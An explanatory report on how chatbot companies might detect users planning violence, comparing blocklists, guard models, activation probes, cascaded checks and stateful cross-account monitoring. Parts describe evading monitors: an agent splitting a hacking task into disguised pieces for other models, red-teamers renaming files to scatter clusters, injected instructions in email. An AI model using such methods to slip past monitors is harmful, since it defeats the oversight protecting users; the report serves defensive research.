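Threats that someone takes seriously enough to investigate are closer to what a company's reviewers see. Many American schools have teams that assess students who make threats. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (2026) covers 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them (10.9%), and 38 involved a serious injury. The University of Virginia reports that in an earlier study of Virginia schools, students tried to carry out 62 of 1,865 threats (3.3%), and nobody was seriously hurt.

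A larger share of cases involving attempted violence does not necessarily mean more serious violence. CNA (2026) summarises a study of 166 schools in five states in which students attempted violence in 234 cases, about 10% of the total. Of those attempts, 57 were averted. Of the 177 that went ahead, seven caused serious injuries and 102 caused no injuries.

These figures probably understate how dangerous the threats would have been without a response. The schools assessed the students and could act to protect people, which may have prevented some threats from being carried out. Schoolchildren's threats also differ from an adult's messages to a chatbot. Still, the figures are a better guide to what follows a threat than any study of killers alone.

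### Why specialists manage cases over time

Silver and colleagues concluded that "no single warning sign, checklist, or algorithm" identifies a future attacker, though they had not tested a modern language model. They warned readers not to use the behaviours they recorded to predict violence. For most of those behaviours, they had no comparison with people who never attacked, so they could not tell how often harmless people behave the same way. Anyone who trains a detector only on attackers' histories has the same problem.

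The danger a person poses also changes over time. Schildkraut and colleagues use a model called the Path to Intended Violence, which runs from a grievance through violent thoughts, planning and preparation to testing the target's defences and attacking. People can skip stages, turn back or stay at one stage for years. In the 63 cases where the researchers could date the planning, it lasted from less than a day to more than nine years and averaged about ten months. A judgement that was correct in March may be wrong by June if the user has since lost his job or found a new one.

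Threat assessment teams therefore try to reduce a person's risk as well as estimate it. They may arrange treatment, address the grievance or limit access to weapons, and then reassess the case. This makes accuracy harder to measure, because a dangerous person whom the team helps will be counted as a false alarm. A chatbot company is badly placed to do this work, although it can keep watching a user's account as long as it doesn't ban them.

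Involving the authorities does not guarantee that a threat will be handled well either. The Police Executive Research Forum (2026), an American policing research group, notes that police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker from repeated mental health visits, and had once taken guns from the home and later returned them. The group argues that identifying threats will be much easier than deciding what to do about them. That seems to underestimate how hard identification is, at least for a company searching through a billion users, but the group's warning about deciding how to respond is fair.

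### How context changes the odds

The one-in-a-million figure is the base rate among everyone who uses a service. Reviewers see only accounts that software has already flagged, and the base rate among those may be thousands of times higher. They also often see several days of a user's messages instead of one angry sentence.

In *Threats to kill* (2007), Warren, Mullen and colleagues followed 613 people convicted of threatening to kill someone in Victoria, Australia. Within ten years, courts had convicted 44% of them of further violence, and 19 people (3%) had committed a homicide. A statistical model based on factors such as age at first conviction and substance misuse identified 67% of those who became violent. It also wrongly flagged 29% of the others, a false positive rate 290 times that of the first detector in the example above. Its precision was still 64%, because violence was so common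 in the group. If one in a million users were dangerous, the same model would have a precision of about 0.0002%.

These people had made threats that frightened a victim and led to a conviction, often alongside more serious offences, and most of their later violence was not homicide. ChatGPT users flagged by software are probably a much less dangerous group. But even a modest rise in the base rate improves precision. If one in 100 accounts reaching an investigator posed a real threat, a check with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 48%.

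Context can also help an assessor tell real threats from false alarms. In the Florida study, about a third of the threats that school teams judged serious led to an attack, compared with fewer than a tenth of the others. But a school can talk to the student, his teachers and his parents, while an AI company has mostly the messages. More messages help only if planners and harmless users write differently. Four days of messages from a novelist writing from a killer's point of view may look worse than a planner's two careful questions. OpenAI could show how much context helps its reviewers by publishing the number of accounts that reach each stage and the share that reviewers judge to be real threats.

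## Detecting violent intent within one conversation

The software that picks out conversations for staff to read ranges from simple word lists to a second language model that reasons about the conversation. The hypothetical user who spent four days writing about his former colleagues is hard for all of these systems to detect because he never states a threat.

Many of the best measurements come from research on chemical weapons and hacking. They show how each method works and what it costs, but not how many people planning a shooting or stabbing it would catch.

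### Blocklists and hash matching

A blocklist contains words, phrases or web addresses. Software compares each message with the list and flags any match. This takes almost no computing power, and a reviewer can see which entry caused the flag. But the software ignores context, so it treats the word "kill" the same way in a threat, a line from *Macbeth* and a question about a frozen computer program. A longer list catches more threats but also flags more harmless messages. The invented user's messages might match nothing, since he can ask how long police take to reach an office building without using a violent word.

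Hash matching detects copies of known images and videos. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each known file and compares it with the hashes of files that users upload. Some methods also recognise copies with small changes, such as a different size. The outside tools that OpenAI names, a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, detect child sexual abuse material. Hash matching could also recognise a past attacker's video, but it can't detect a plan that someone has just written, because there is no earlier copy to match.

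### Classifiers and guard models

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. People or AI models first label thousands of texts, for example as violent or harmless. During training, software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers mostly match those labels. The finished classifier gives each new message a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the company compares with its threshold. Small classifiers need so little computing power that companies can run them on all content. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

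What a classifier learns depends on how its training examples are labeled. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes 30,000 posts, drawn about equally from incel forums, the social network Parler and political discussions on Reddit. Because people use the word "violence" loosely, a post was labeled violent only if it threatened or used physical force or power and was likely to result in harm. This definition includes force against oneself and psychological harm, so it covers more than violent planning. A classifier trained on these posts would learn to recognize public threats, but it might miss a user who asks about police response times without threatening anyone.

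Guard models are language models that developers have retrained to check text for harmful content. Many use a fixed list of harms. *Opir* (2026) has an unusually detailed list, with 30 entries under violence and physical harm, including planning a murder, planning an ambush, acquiring firearms, and threatening a school or workplace.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the AI company Reflection has released for anyone to download. The model takes a user's message, with the earlier conversation as context, and produces 14 scores, one for each type of harm. It can also score the chatbot's reply. It needs little computing because it processes the text once and generates no text of its own. The seven other models in the comparison needed about 2 to 14 times as much computing for each item.

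A panel of language models labelled about 60,000 of the guard model's training examples. In a sample of such labels, the panel agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 88% of user requests and 83% of replies. A guard model that reproduced every one of the panel's labels would therefore still disagree with the human majority on about one request in eight.

Papers on guard models often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

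F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector in the earlier table of 100 conversations, with 80% recall and 47% precision, has an F1 of 59%. Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the base rate, so a test set full of harmful messages produces a much higher F1 than real traffic would. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful replies. The next best models caught about 66% of each. These figures combine all 14 types of harm.

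A user planning violence may only hint at it in a request, while a harmful reply contains the instructions or encouragement itself. If the chatbot refuses, or if the user's questions have harmless answers, the detector must rely on the user's messages alone.

A fixed list is also hard to change, because a company that revises its rules may have to retrain the model. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small guard model that avoids this by taking the text along with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes violence. The score depends on how likely the model is to produce "yes" rather than "no" as the next word. A company could ask whether a user appears to be preparing to hurt people at a real workplace, but the model could still answer badly if its 54 million training examples included few cases like that.

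### Monitor models that reason from a written policy

Monitor models can follow a policy several pages long. One of them is gpt-oss-safeguard, the downloadable model that OpenAI offers to other developers. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller of the model's two versions. The researchers put detailed safety policies in one part of the input and the user's prompt and the chatbot's response in another. The model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a separate verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that take their policy as input, also keeps the policy apart from the conversation.

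The policy has to define violent intent. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) includes the definition given to a language model that searched real conversations for violent thoughts. The definition covers explicit threats, plans or wishes to physically hurt other people, now or in the future. It includes planning details, identified targets and requests for methods, and excludes past intentions, video games, fiction, role-play and metaphor.

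Under this definition, the invented user is a borderline case. He has not explicitly threatened anyone, but his question about police response times could be a planning detail. His description of people running could belong to a screenplay, which the definition excludes. A monitor model can consider all of this and write an explanation for a reviewer to check. If the company decides that a grievance plus questions about security should count, it can add a sentence to the policy without retraining the model.

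This flexibility takes more computing, because the model has to process the policy and then write its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RealGuard* (2026) describes guard models that reason in internal numbers instead of written text and reach a decision in 27 to 57 milliseconds. That is 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and implies that GuardReasoner takes between about a third of a second and nine-tenths of a second. Such a delay matters little if the conversation is going into a reviewer's queue, but it is more of a problem if the company wants to check every reply before the user sees it.

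Monitor models are also hard to adjust. Ovalle and colleagues gave their policy to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, and it nearly matched Iris Content Guard's F1 score for requests (88.5% against 88.8%). Under the 5% limit on false positives, however, it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests. The scores of reasoning models tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so many mistaken flags look as certain as correct ones. Raising the threshold enough to remove the mistakes also removes many real cases. This is a serious drawback for a company with few reviewers, which will want to raise its threshold.

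### Activation probes

While a chatbot works out its reply, it turns each token of the conversation into long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that works on those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers find w and b by training the probe on labelled conversations.

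Probes need little extra computation because the chatbot has already done most of the work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

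A probe can produce a new score after every token, so it can stop a reply halfway through. Scoring this often also gives it many chances to make a mistake. Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens during training and keeps a running average during deployment, so that one oddly high score does not block a reply. Anthropic trained its probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

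Google uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on very long ones. The simplest design averaged its scores over the whole input, so a harmful passage had little effect on the result. A newer design uses the highest-scoring stretch of text and missed only 3% of attacks in long inputs. This approach can also flag harmless inputs, because a long text has many places where a high score can occur. One variant flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

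*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with a memory, so that each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra processor slowed the service by 0.6%. The passages all concerned hacking, and language models had labelled them for both training and testing, which may have favoured the probe because it had learned from labels of the same kind.

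A company could train a probe on violent planning in the same way if it runs the chatbot itself and has access to the activations. It would need a new probe for each new model. It would also need many realistic examples of people planning violence and of people writing about it for harmless reasons, and examples of planning are scarce. A probe gives a score without an explanation, so a reviewer would still have to read the conversation to find out what caused the flag.

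### Passing hard cases to a costlier check

Companies can combine these methods by running a cheap check on everything and a better one on whatever the first check flags. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is:

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

When the first check is a probe, c₁ is close to zero. Anthropic tested such a system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The system then combined both scores and would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

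Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three others:

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate checks of the prompt and the reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

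Reading the prompt and reply together helps because each can look harmless without the other. Doing so increased the computation needed by half, but using two stages more than offset the increase. Anthropic paid people to look for ways around the final system, and they found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The system is aimed at weapons capable of mass harm, and it responds by blocking the reply. If 0.05% of exchanges went to human reviewers instead, a service handling a billion exchanges a day would send them half a million cases a day.

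A two-stage system works best if the stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A company looking for violent planning might likewise benefit from pairing a probe with a monitor model, since the two use different information. But the second stage only checks conversations that the first flags, so it can't catch planning that the first misses.

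Google's system instead accepts the probe's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to the second stage, a language model. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a slightly lower error rate than with Flash alone, although the margins of error overlapped. The combined system cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

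"Error rate" here involves a value judgement. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. That makes sense for a system that interrupts programmers, but a company looking for people who may be about to kill someone might choose a different ratio, and could then prefer a different detector.

The first stage also has to suit the subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has described a filter whose first step checks whether a conversation is about biology. That removes most traffic, but a filter for the subject of violence would also send crime novels and history essays to the next stage. Detecting violent planning therefore needs a first stage that can recognise at least some signs of intent, which is harder to do with little compute.

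### How accurately detectors recognise violence

Much of the evidence on violence comes from artificial text. *Shieldstral* uses a test in which a language model rewrites harmless sentences to contain a particular kind of harm, and the detector must distinguish that kind from a similar one, such as physical violence from kidnapping. The paper's own guard model had an F1 of 91.3% on the test, but that score covers 52 narrow kinds of harm, not only violence. A high score shows only that a model can recognise harm in a sentence written to contain it.

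Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, many of whom had developed delusions. A Google language model scored each user message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the definition of violent thoughts, given the three messages before it. The researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10. The model flagged 133 messages, and two researchers read them all and confirmed 82. Its precision was therefore 61.7%, compared with 85.2% for suicidal thoughts.

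The 51 mistakes were a tiny fraction of the messages the model checked, but they made up 38% of its flags. Violent thoughts were probably much more common in this group than among ordinary users, so the same error rate would give lower precision on a public service. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen messages and found no violent thoughts that the model had missed, but that sample is far too small to estimate recall.

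Role-play was particularly hard to distinguish from sincere statements, so the researchers revised the model's instructions many times. Delusions make this harder because they can make a sincere threat sound like fiction. One participant wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, a threat that a detector could misclassify as a science-fiction story.

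People find these judgements difficult too. Seven researchers checked 560 messages for the study's 28 behaviours, most of them unrelated to violence. Three researchers judged each message separately, and all three agreed on 74% of the messages. If careful readers disagree that often, some of a detector's apparent mistakes will be cases with no clear answer.

Google's tests of monitors for hacking requests suggest that a monitor for violence could wrongly flag novelists much more often than most users. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests, but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. For the probe that the researchers chose for further tests, the rates were 0.7% and 6.7%. The overall false positive rate can therefore be low even when a small group of users receives most of the false alarms. For violence, that group would probably include crime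 writers, people who play violent games with a chatbot, and victims of threats asking for advice. Companies could show how these users are affected by reporting separate error rates for fiction and for requests from people in danger.

Accuracy also varies by language. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a computer chip, compares several guard models on general harm. Meta's Llama Guard 4 trailed a model a third of its size by 13 to 15 F1 points in English, and by more in other languages. False alarm rates in the same paper ranged from 9.8% to 29.2% across guard models. Iris Content Guard is intended only for English, and Moore and colleagues left out chat logs in other languages. Checks may therefore be much less reliable for a threat in Tagalog or Polish.

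Dialect and slang could cause similar mistakes within one language. "I'm going to murder him" often means that someone is annoyed, and a detector trained on formal English may misjudge less familiar expressions of the same kind. A single score for English cannot reveal this, so researchers would have to compare how often a detector flags harmless messages from speakers of different dialects.

### Finding the point where harm begins

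A long conversation can become dangerous gradually, without any one message standing out. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether and when monitors notice this change. The University of Oxford researchers built about 6,200 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email and web search. In some, a user divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless individually. In others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through outside material, such as an email. The benchmark also contains harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

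They compared 17 monitor configurations using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every harmful transcript scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions in light of the whole conversation reached 0.95 on the divided tasks and 0.99 on the outside instructions. A monitor that judged the content of every message reached 0.96 on the divided tasks but only 0.52 on the outside instructions. Since a monitor can do well on one threat and badly on another, the hacking and weapons results should be applied to violence with caution.

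AUC does not measure when a monitor raises the alarm. Pramod and colleagues therefore marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email, which is harmless until sent. The window opens when the agent commits to sending the email and closes when it passes stolen financial information to the attacker.

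On the divided tasks, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of harmful transcripts, but even the best monitor put its first flag inside the window only half the time. Most of the badly timed flags came too early. Of the 21 of these that the researchers examined, many were triggered by preparatory steps that did no direct harm themselves, and one had nothing harmful before it. The right moment is also debatable, since two AI models that independently marked where harm began in 40 transcripts chose the same message in only 27.

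Flagging too early is less of a problem when monitoring users for violence than when monitoring an AI agent's actions. An email that an agent drafts but nobody sends does no harm, and stopping the agent too soon wastes the user's time. A person asking about entrances and police response times may be preparing to act away from the computer, and a reviewer would want to know before that happens. It would still be too early to send police to the person's home based on those questions alone.

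In some transcripts the agent refused at the first harmful step, but most of the models that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. But a user who was refused help with a killing may still intend to kill, so a company looking for violent intent would want many of those flags. It should score its detectors by what the user appears to intend as well as by what the chatbot did.

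Monitoring a whole conversation also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads everything each time a message arrives processes one message, then two, then three. For 100 messages of equal length, that adds up to 5,050 message readings instead of 100, not counting the monitor's own written reasoning. A company can reduce the computation by checking less often, but the monitor may then take longer to detect a change.

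The benchmark allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but on a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, flagging 10% of harmless users would produce about 120 million false alarms a week. The benchmark also cannot show how the monitors would perform under a much stricter limit, because it tests the divided tasks against only about 525 harmless transcripts. A single false alarm is therefore a false positive rate of about 0.2%, twice that of the first detector in the earlier example of a billion-user service.

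## Detecting patterns across conversations and accounts

Some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, as OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026. Suppose the man with a grievance against his former colleagues opens a new chat every day. On Monday he describes how they humiliated him. On Tuesday he asks for a scene in which people run out of an office. On Wednesday he asks how long police take to reach the business district, and on Thursday when office cleaners usually finish. Many harmless people write each of these things, so a detector that checks each chat separately is unlikely to flag any of them.

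Reading the four chats together helps because evidence accumulates across them. Suppose the odds that a user is planning violence start at one in a million, and the man shows three signs that are each 20 times as common among planners as among other users. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, to about 1 in 125. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A thriller writer would show all three signs for the same reason, so the second and third should raise a reviewer's suspicion much less than the multiplication implies. Harmless users are also more likely to have written something alarming when the record is longer.

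Stateful monitoring keeps a record across messages, conversations or accounts instead of assessing each one separately. The record can be a short note about one user or a running index of what thousands of unrelated users have asked.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, introduced safety summaries. These are short, factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists, some with forensic experience, advised the company on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

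The summaries change what ChatGPT says. If ChatGPT has a summary of Monday's grievance on Thursday, it can treat the question about cleaners with more suspicion. It may try to calm the man, leave out details or steer him towards something safer. OpenAI says it doesn't use the summaries to personalise ordinary conversations.

OpenAI measured the effect by counting how often the model gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations. Within long single conversations, safe responses improved by 16% in cases of harm to others and by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 52% and 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The improvement within single conversations presumably comes from new training rather than the summaries, since there is no earlier chat to summarise.

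OpenAI did not publish the rates of safe responses before and after. If 52% is a relative increase, the rate could have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. It can't have started above 66%, or it would have passed 100%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it can't have started above 48%. Either way, the model had previously failed at least a third of the tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI had built the tests to be hard, so they are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The two gains are also hard to compare without the rates, since 52% may be larger than 16% only because the model started from a lower rate.

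These results also measure how the model replies, not whether OpenAI detects users planning violence. ChatGPT could answer the man cautiously on Thursday without anyone at OpenAI learning about him. The company doesn't say whether a safety summary can itself cause an account to be flagged, or whether reviewers see the summaries when they assess an account.

OpenAI also graded the summaries. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that about two-thirds of the summaries scored 4 and the rest scored 5, or that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5, which would be much worse. A false summary can do more damage than a single bad reply because it may affect every relevant chat until it expires. If the summariser records a short story as a real plan, the writer could get guarded answers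 for weeks without knowing why.

In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and replies written without them. That is reassuring for most users, but it is weak evidence about people with a mistaken summary, because they would be a tiny part of any sample of ordinary conversations.

### Summarising a user's history for reviewers

A reviewer who wants to know what someone has been doing for a month needs more than a short note. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes how Anthropic produces a fuller account. The company had begun letting Claude operate a computer four months earlier. When a user asks Claude to click a button, a reviewer can't tell from that click alone whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers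 with fake clicks.

The method first uses a language model to condense each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular exchanges. Because each exchange is read in full only once, the method avoids much of the rereading that makes long conversations take so much computation to monitor.

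Anthropic's reviewers start with the report. If they agree that it points to a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others. They need the random sample because a model told to look for harm tends to cite the worst things a person wrote. For example, a reviewer would read a violent speech differently after seeing twenty pages of stage directions around it.

Staff who compared the short summaries with the originals judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. A report built on 100 summaries would therefore include about four inaccurate ones. Sumers and colleagues called the user-level reports "highly reliable" and measured their precision and recall against human judgement, but did not publish the figures.

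The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm its instructions hadn't listed, which shows that a model can detect dangers it wasn't instructed to look for. But the worst behaviour the team found outside known testers was advertising spam, so these attempts probably came from testers and are weaker evidence about real bombers.

This method suits the man with the grievance best of those described here, because it lets a reviewer see his four days of conversations on one page. But it was built for computer tasks, where intent is often visible in what Claude is asked to do. In a chat about resentment and office buildings, the summariser has to infer intent, and it may leave out the street address that would have made his intent clear.

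### Finding an attack divided among many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University studied a harder version of the problem, in which the evidence is scattered over accounts that appear unrelated. They first built a distributed attack. One AI model receives a hacking task, splits it into pieces that look like ordinary engineering, and gives each piece to a stronger model in a fresh session without revealing the purpose. One of these models lists the files in a folder, for example, while another searches a file for text.

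The supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the test tasks alone, but it solved about 37% with GPT-5.2 models completing disguised pieces of the work. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor, which judged one session at a time, caught this attack about 20% of the time. It caught nearly every attack that divided the work within a single conversation.

Their stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps:

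1. A language model scores the request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, using only the current session.
2. Another model turns the session into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster, or group of similar sessions. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
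4. If the request is suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to block the request.

To decide whether a cluster has collected enough, the system adds up its highest scores:

cluster evidence = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are the k highest suspicion scores in the cluster. Suppose a company investigates any single request that scores above 0.8, and any cluster whose top five scores add up to more than 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would all pass a standard monitor. If they are in the same cluster, their scores add up to 2.5, so the language model reads them together.

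Comparing a request with a few cluster averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay, because the computationally intensive reading happens rarely.

Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among harmless coding and web browsing sessions. They compared the stateful monitor with a standard one that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

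| Harmless sessions for each attack session | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor outperformed the standard monitor in both settings and caught attacks up to 31% earlier. When there were 100 harmless sessions for each attack session, it could catch 85% of attacks while wrongly blocking 4.3% of harmless sessions, compared with 9% for the standard monitor at the same catch rate.

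All of these false positive rates are high for a public service. A rate of 1.47% means wrongly blocking about 400 of 27,200 harmless sessions, and it is nearly 15 times the rate of the first detector in the earlier example of a service with 1.2 billion users. Brown and colleagues also report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real service would have far more than 100 harmless sessions per attack session.

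Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters and delay its discovery. Ambiguous material also stayed in a cluster for too long and caused false alarms. The researchers redesigned the monitor to check several related clusters at once and remove duplicates.

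Surprisingly, the monitor in the exercise also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, because people reused versions of the same prompt even after switching accounts.

### What would have to hold for violence

The study covered only hacking, in simulated traffic. Its method depends on related requests resembling one another, and the requests of someone planning a shooting may not. An embedding would probably place the man's complaint about his colleagues near other people's complaints about work, and his question about cleaners near other questions about office services. To detect a person acting alone, a company would do better to group messages by account than by topic.

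Grouping strangers by topic could also create false alarms. In the days after a mass shooting, many thousands of people ask how the killer got in and what gun he used. Their questions would form a cluster of moderately suspicious requests from many accounts, which the monitor treats as evidence of a coordinated attack. But unlike hackers who divide up a task, most of these people are reacting to the same news rather than working toward a shared goal.

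A company would also have to keep the record long enough. Brown and colleagues inserted whole attacks into a stream of traffic, but a mass shooter may plan for many months. A company that deletes its records after 30 days could never review most of that period at once. Keeping them longer would preserve more evidence, but it would also preserve more outdated suspicions about people who have calmed down, and it would reduce users' privacy.

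Stateful monitoring across accounts looks more promising where several people plan together, or where one person uses several accounts, as in ban evasion.

### Recognising a banned user who returns

OpenAI has to recognise that two accounts belong to the same person if it is to keep banned users out or consider past violations when deciding on a penalty. Its system failed to do this with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and O'Leary gave no figure for how many returning users it finds.

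Companies can look for details that accounts share, such as an email address, phone number, payment card, device or network address. OpenAI doesn't disclose which of these it uses to find banned users, but it can evidently recognise cards and devices. It began limiting the number of paid accounts on one device or card around 2 November 2026, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article about a wave of bans by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

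Most of these details are easy to change. A new email address is free, a free account doesn't require a card, and a VPN hides the user's network address by routing traffic through another computer. Someone determined enough to plan a killing can borrow a phone. A limit on paid accounts does little to stop a person who returns on the free version.

Strict matching also flags the wrong people, because families share computers and dormitories share a network address. Suppose 1,000 users banned for violence return in a month when 50 million other people sign up. A system that recognises 70% of the returning users and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others would flag 700 banned users and 5,000 other people, so only about one match in eight would be correct. Sending a match to a reviewer, or watching the new account more closely, would be safer than closing the account automatically.

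After a wave of bans, people complained on social media on 8 November that their ChatGPT accounts had vanished, often without an email notice. Many had shared or resold access, but some said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves. OpenAI had not explained the bans, so 机器之心 could only speculate that they were connected with the new limits.

People may find it harder to disguise what they write than what device they use. Someone fixated on a former employer will probably mention the same people and the same grievances from a new account, much as Brown and colleagues' testers reused their prompts. A company could compare new conversations with those that led to a ban and have a reviewer look at close matches. This might find an obsessive user quickly, but it would probably miss a careful one who has learned from the first ban what not to write.

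When a banned user opens a new account, a reviewer may see only a few days of messages instead of a year's until the company links the two accounts. Any safety summary from the old account is presumably unavailable too. A ban can therefore make a dangerous person harder to recognise, which is one argument for watching some accounts instead of closing them, but the chatbot might go on helping that person in the meantime.

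### Clustering conversations from many users

Every method described so far starts from a suspicion about particular requests or people. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that year to find misuse that nobody had thought to look for. A model reads each conversation and answers simple questions about it, such as what the user wants done. The system turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore as a map.

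Clio was 94% accurate at reconstructing the mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, a billion would have cost roughly half a million dollars.

For general research, Anthropic discards groups with too few people or conversations, and a model removes any summary containing private information. The version for safety work leaves out both protections. Anthropic can link the results from this version to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

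Clio's successes were in detecting coordinated abuse. It found a network of accounts asking for search keywords on one topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the network appeared on Clio's map separate from the queries that ordinary users have in common. Clio also found accounts that used one complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic did not act automatically on Clio's groups, so staff investigated before removing anyone.

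Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". It is therefore unsuited to finding most violence planned by one person. Someone with a grievance would be lost in large groups of people who complain about work or write thrillers. Removing the minimum group size wouldn't help much, because the grouping method works poorly on rare topics.

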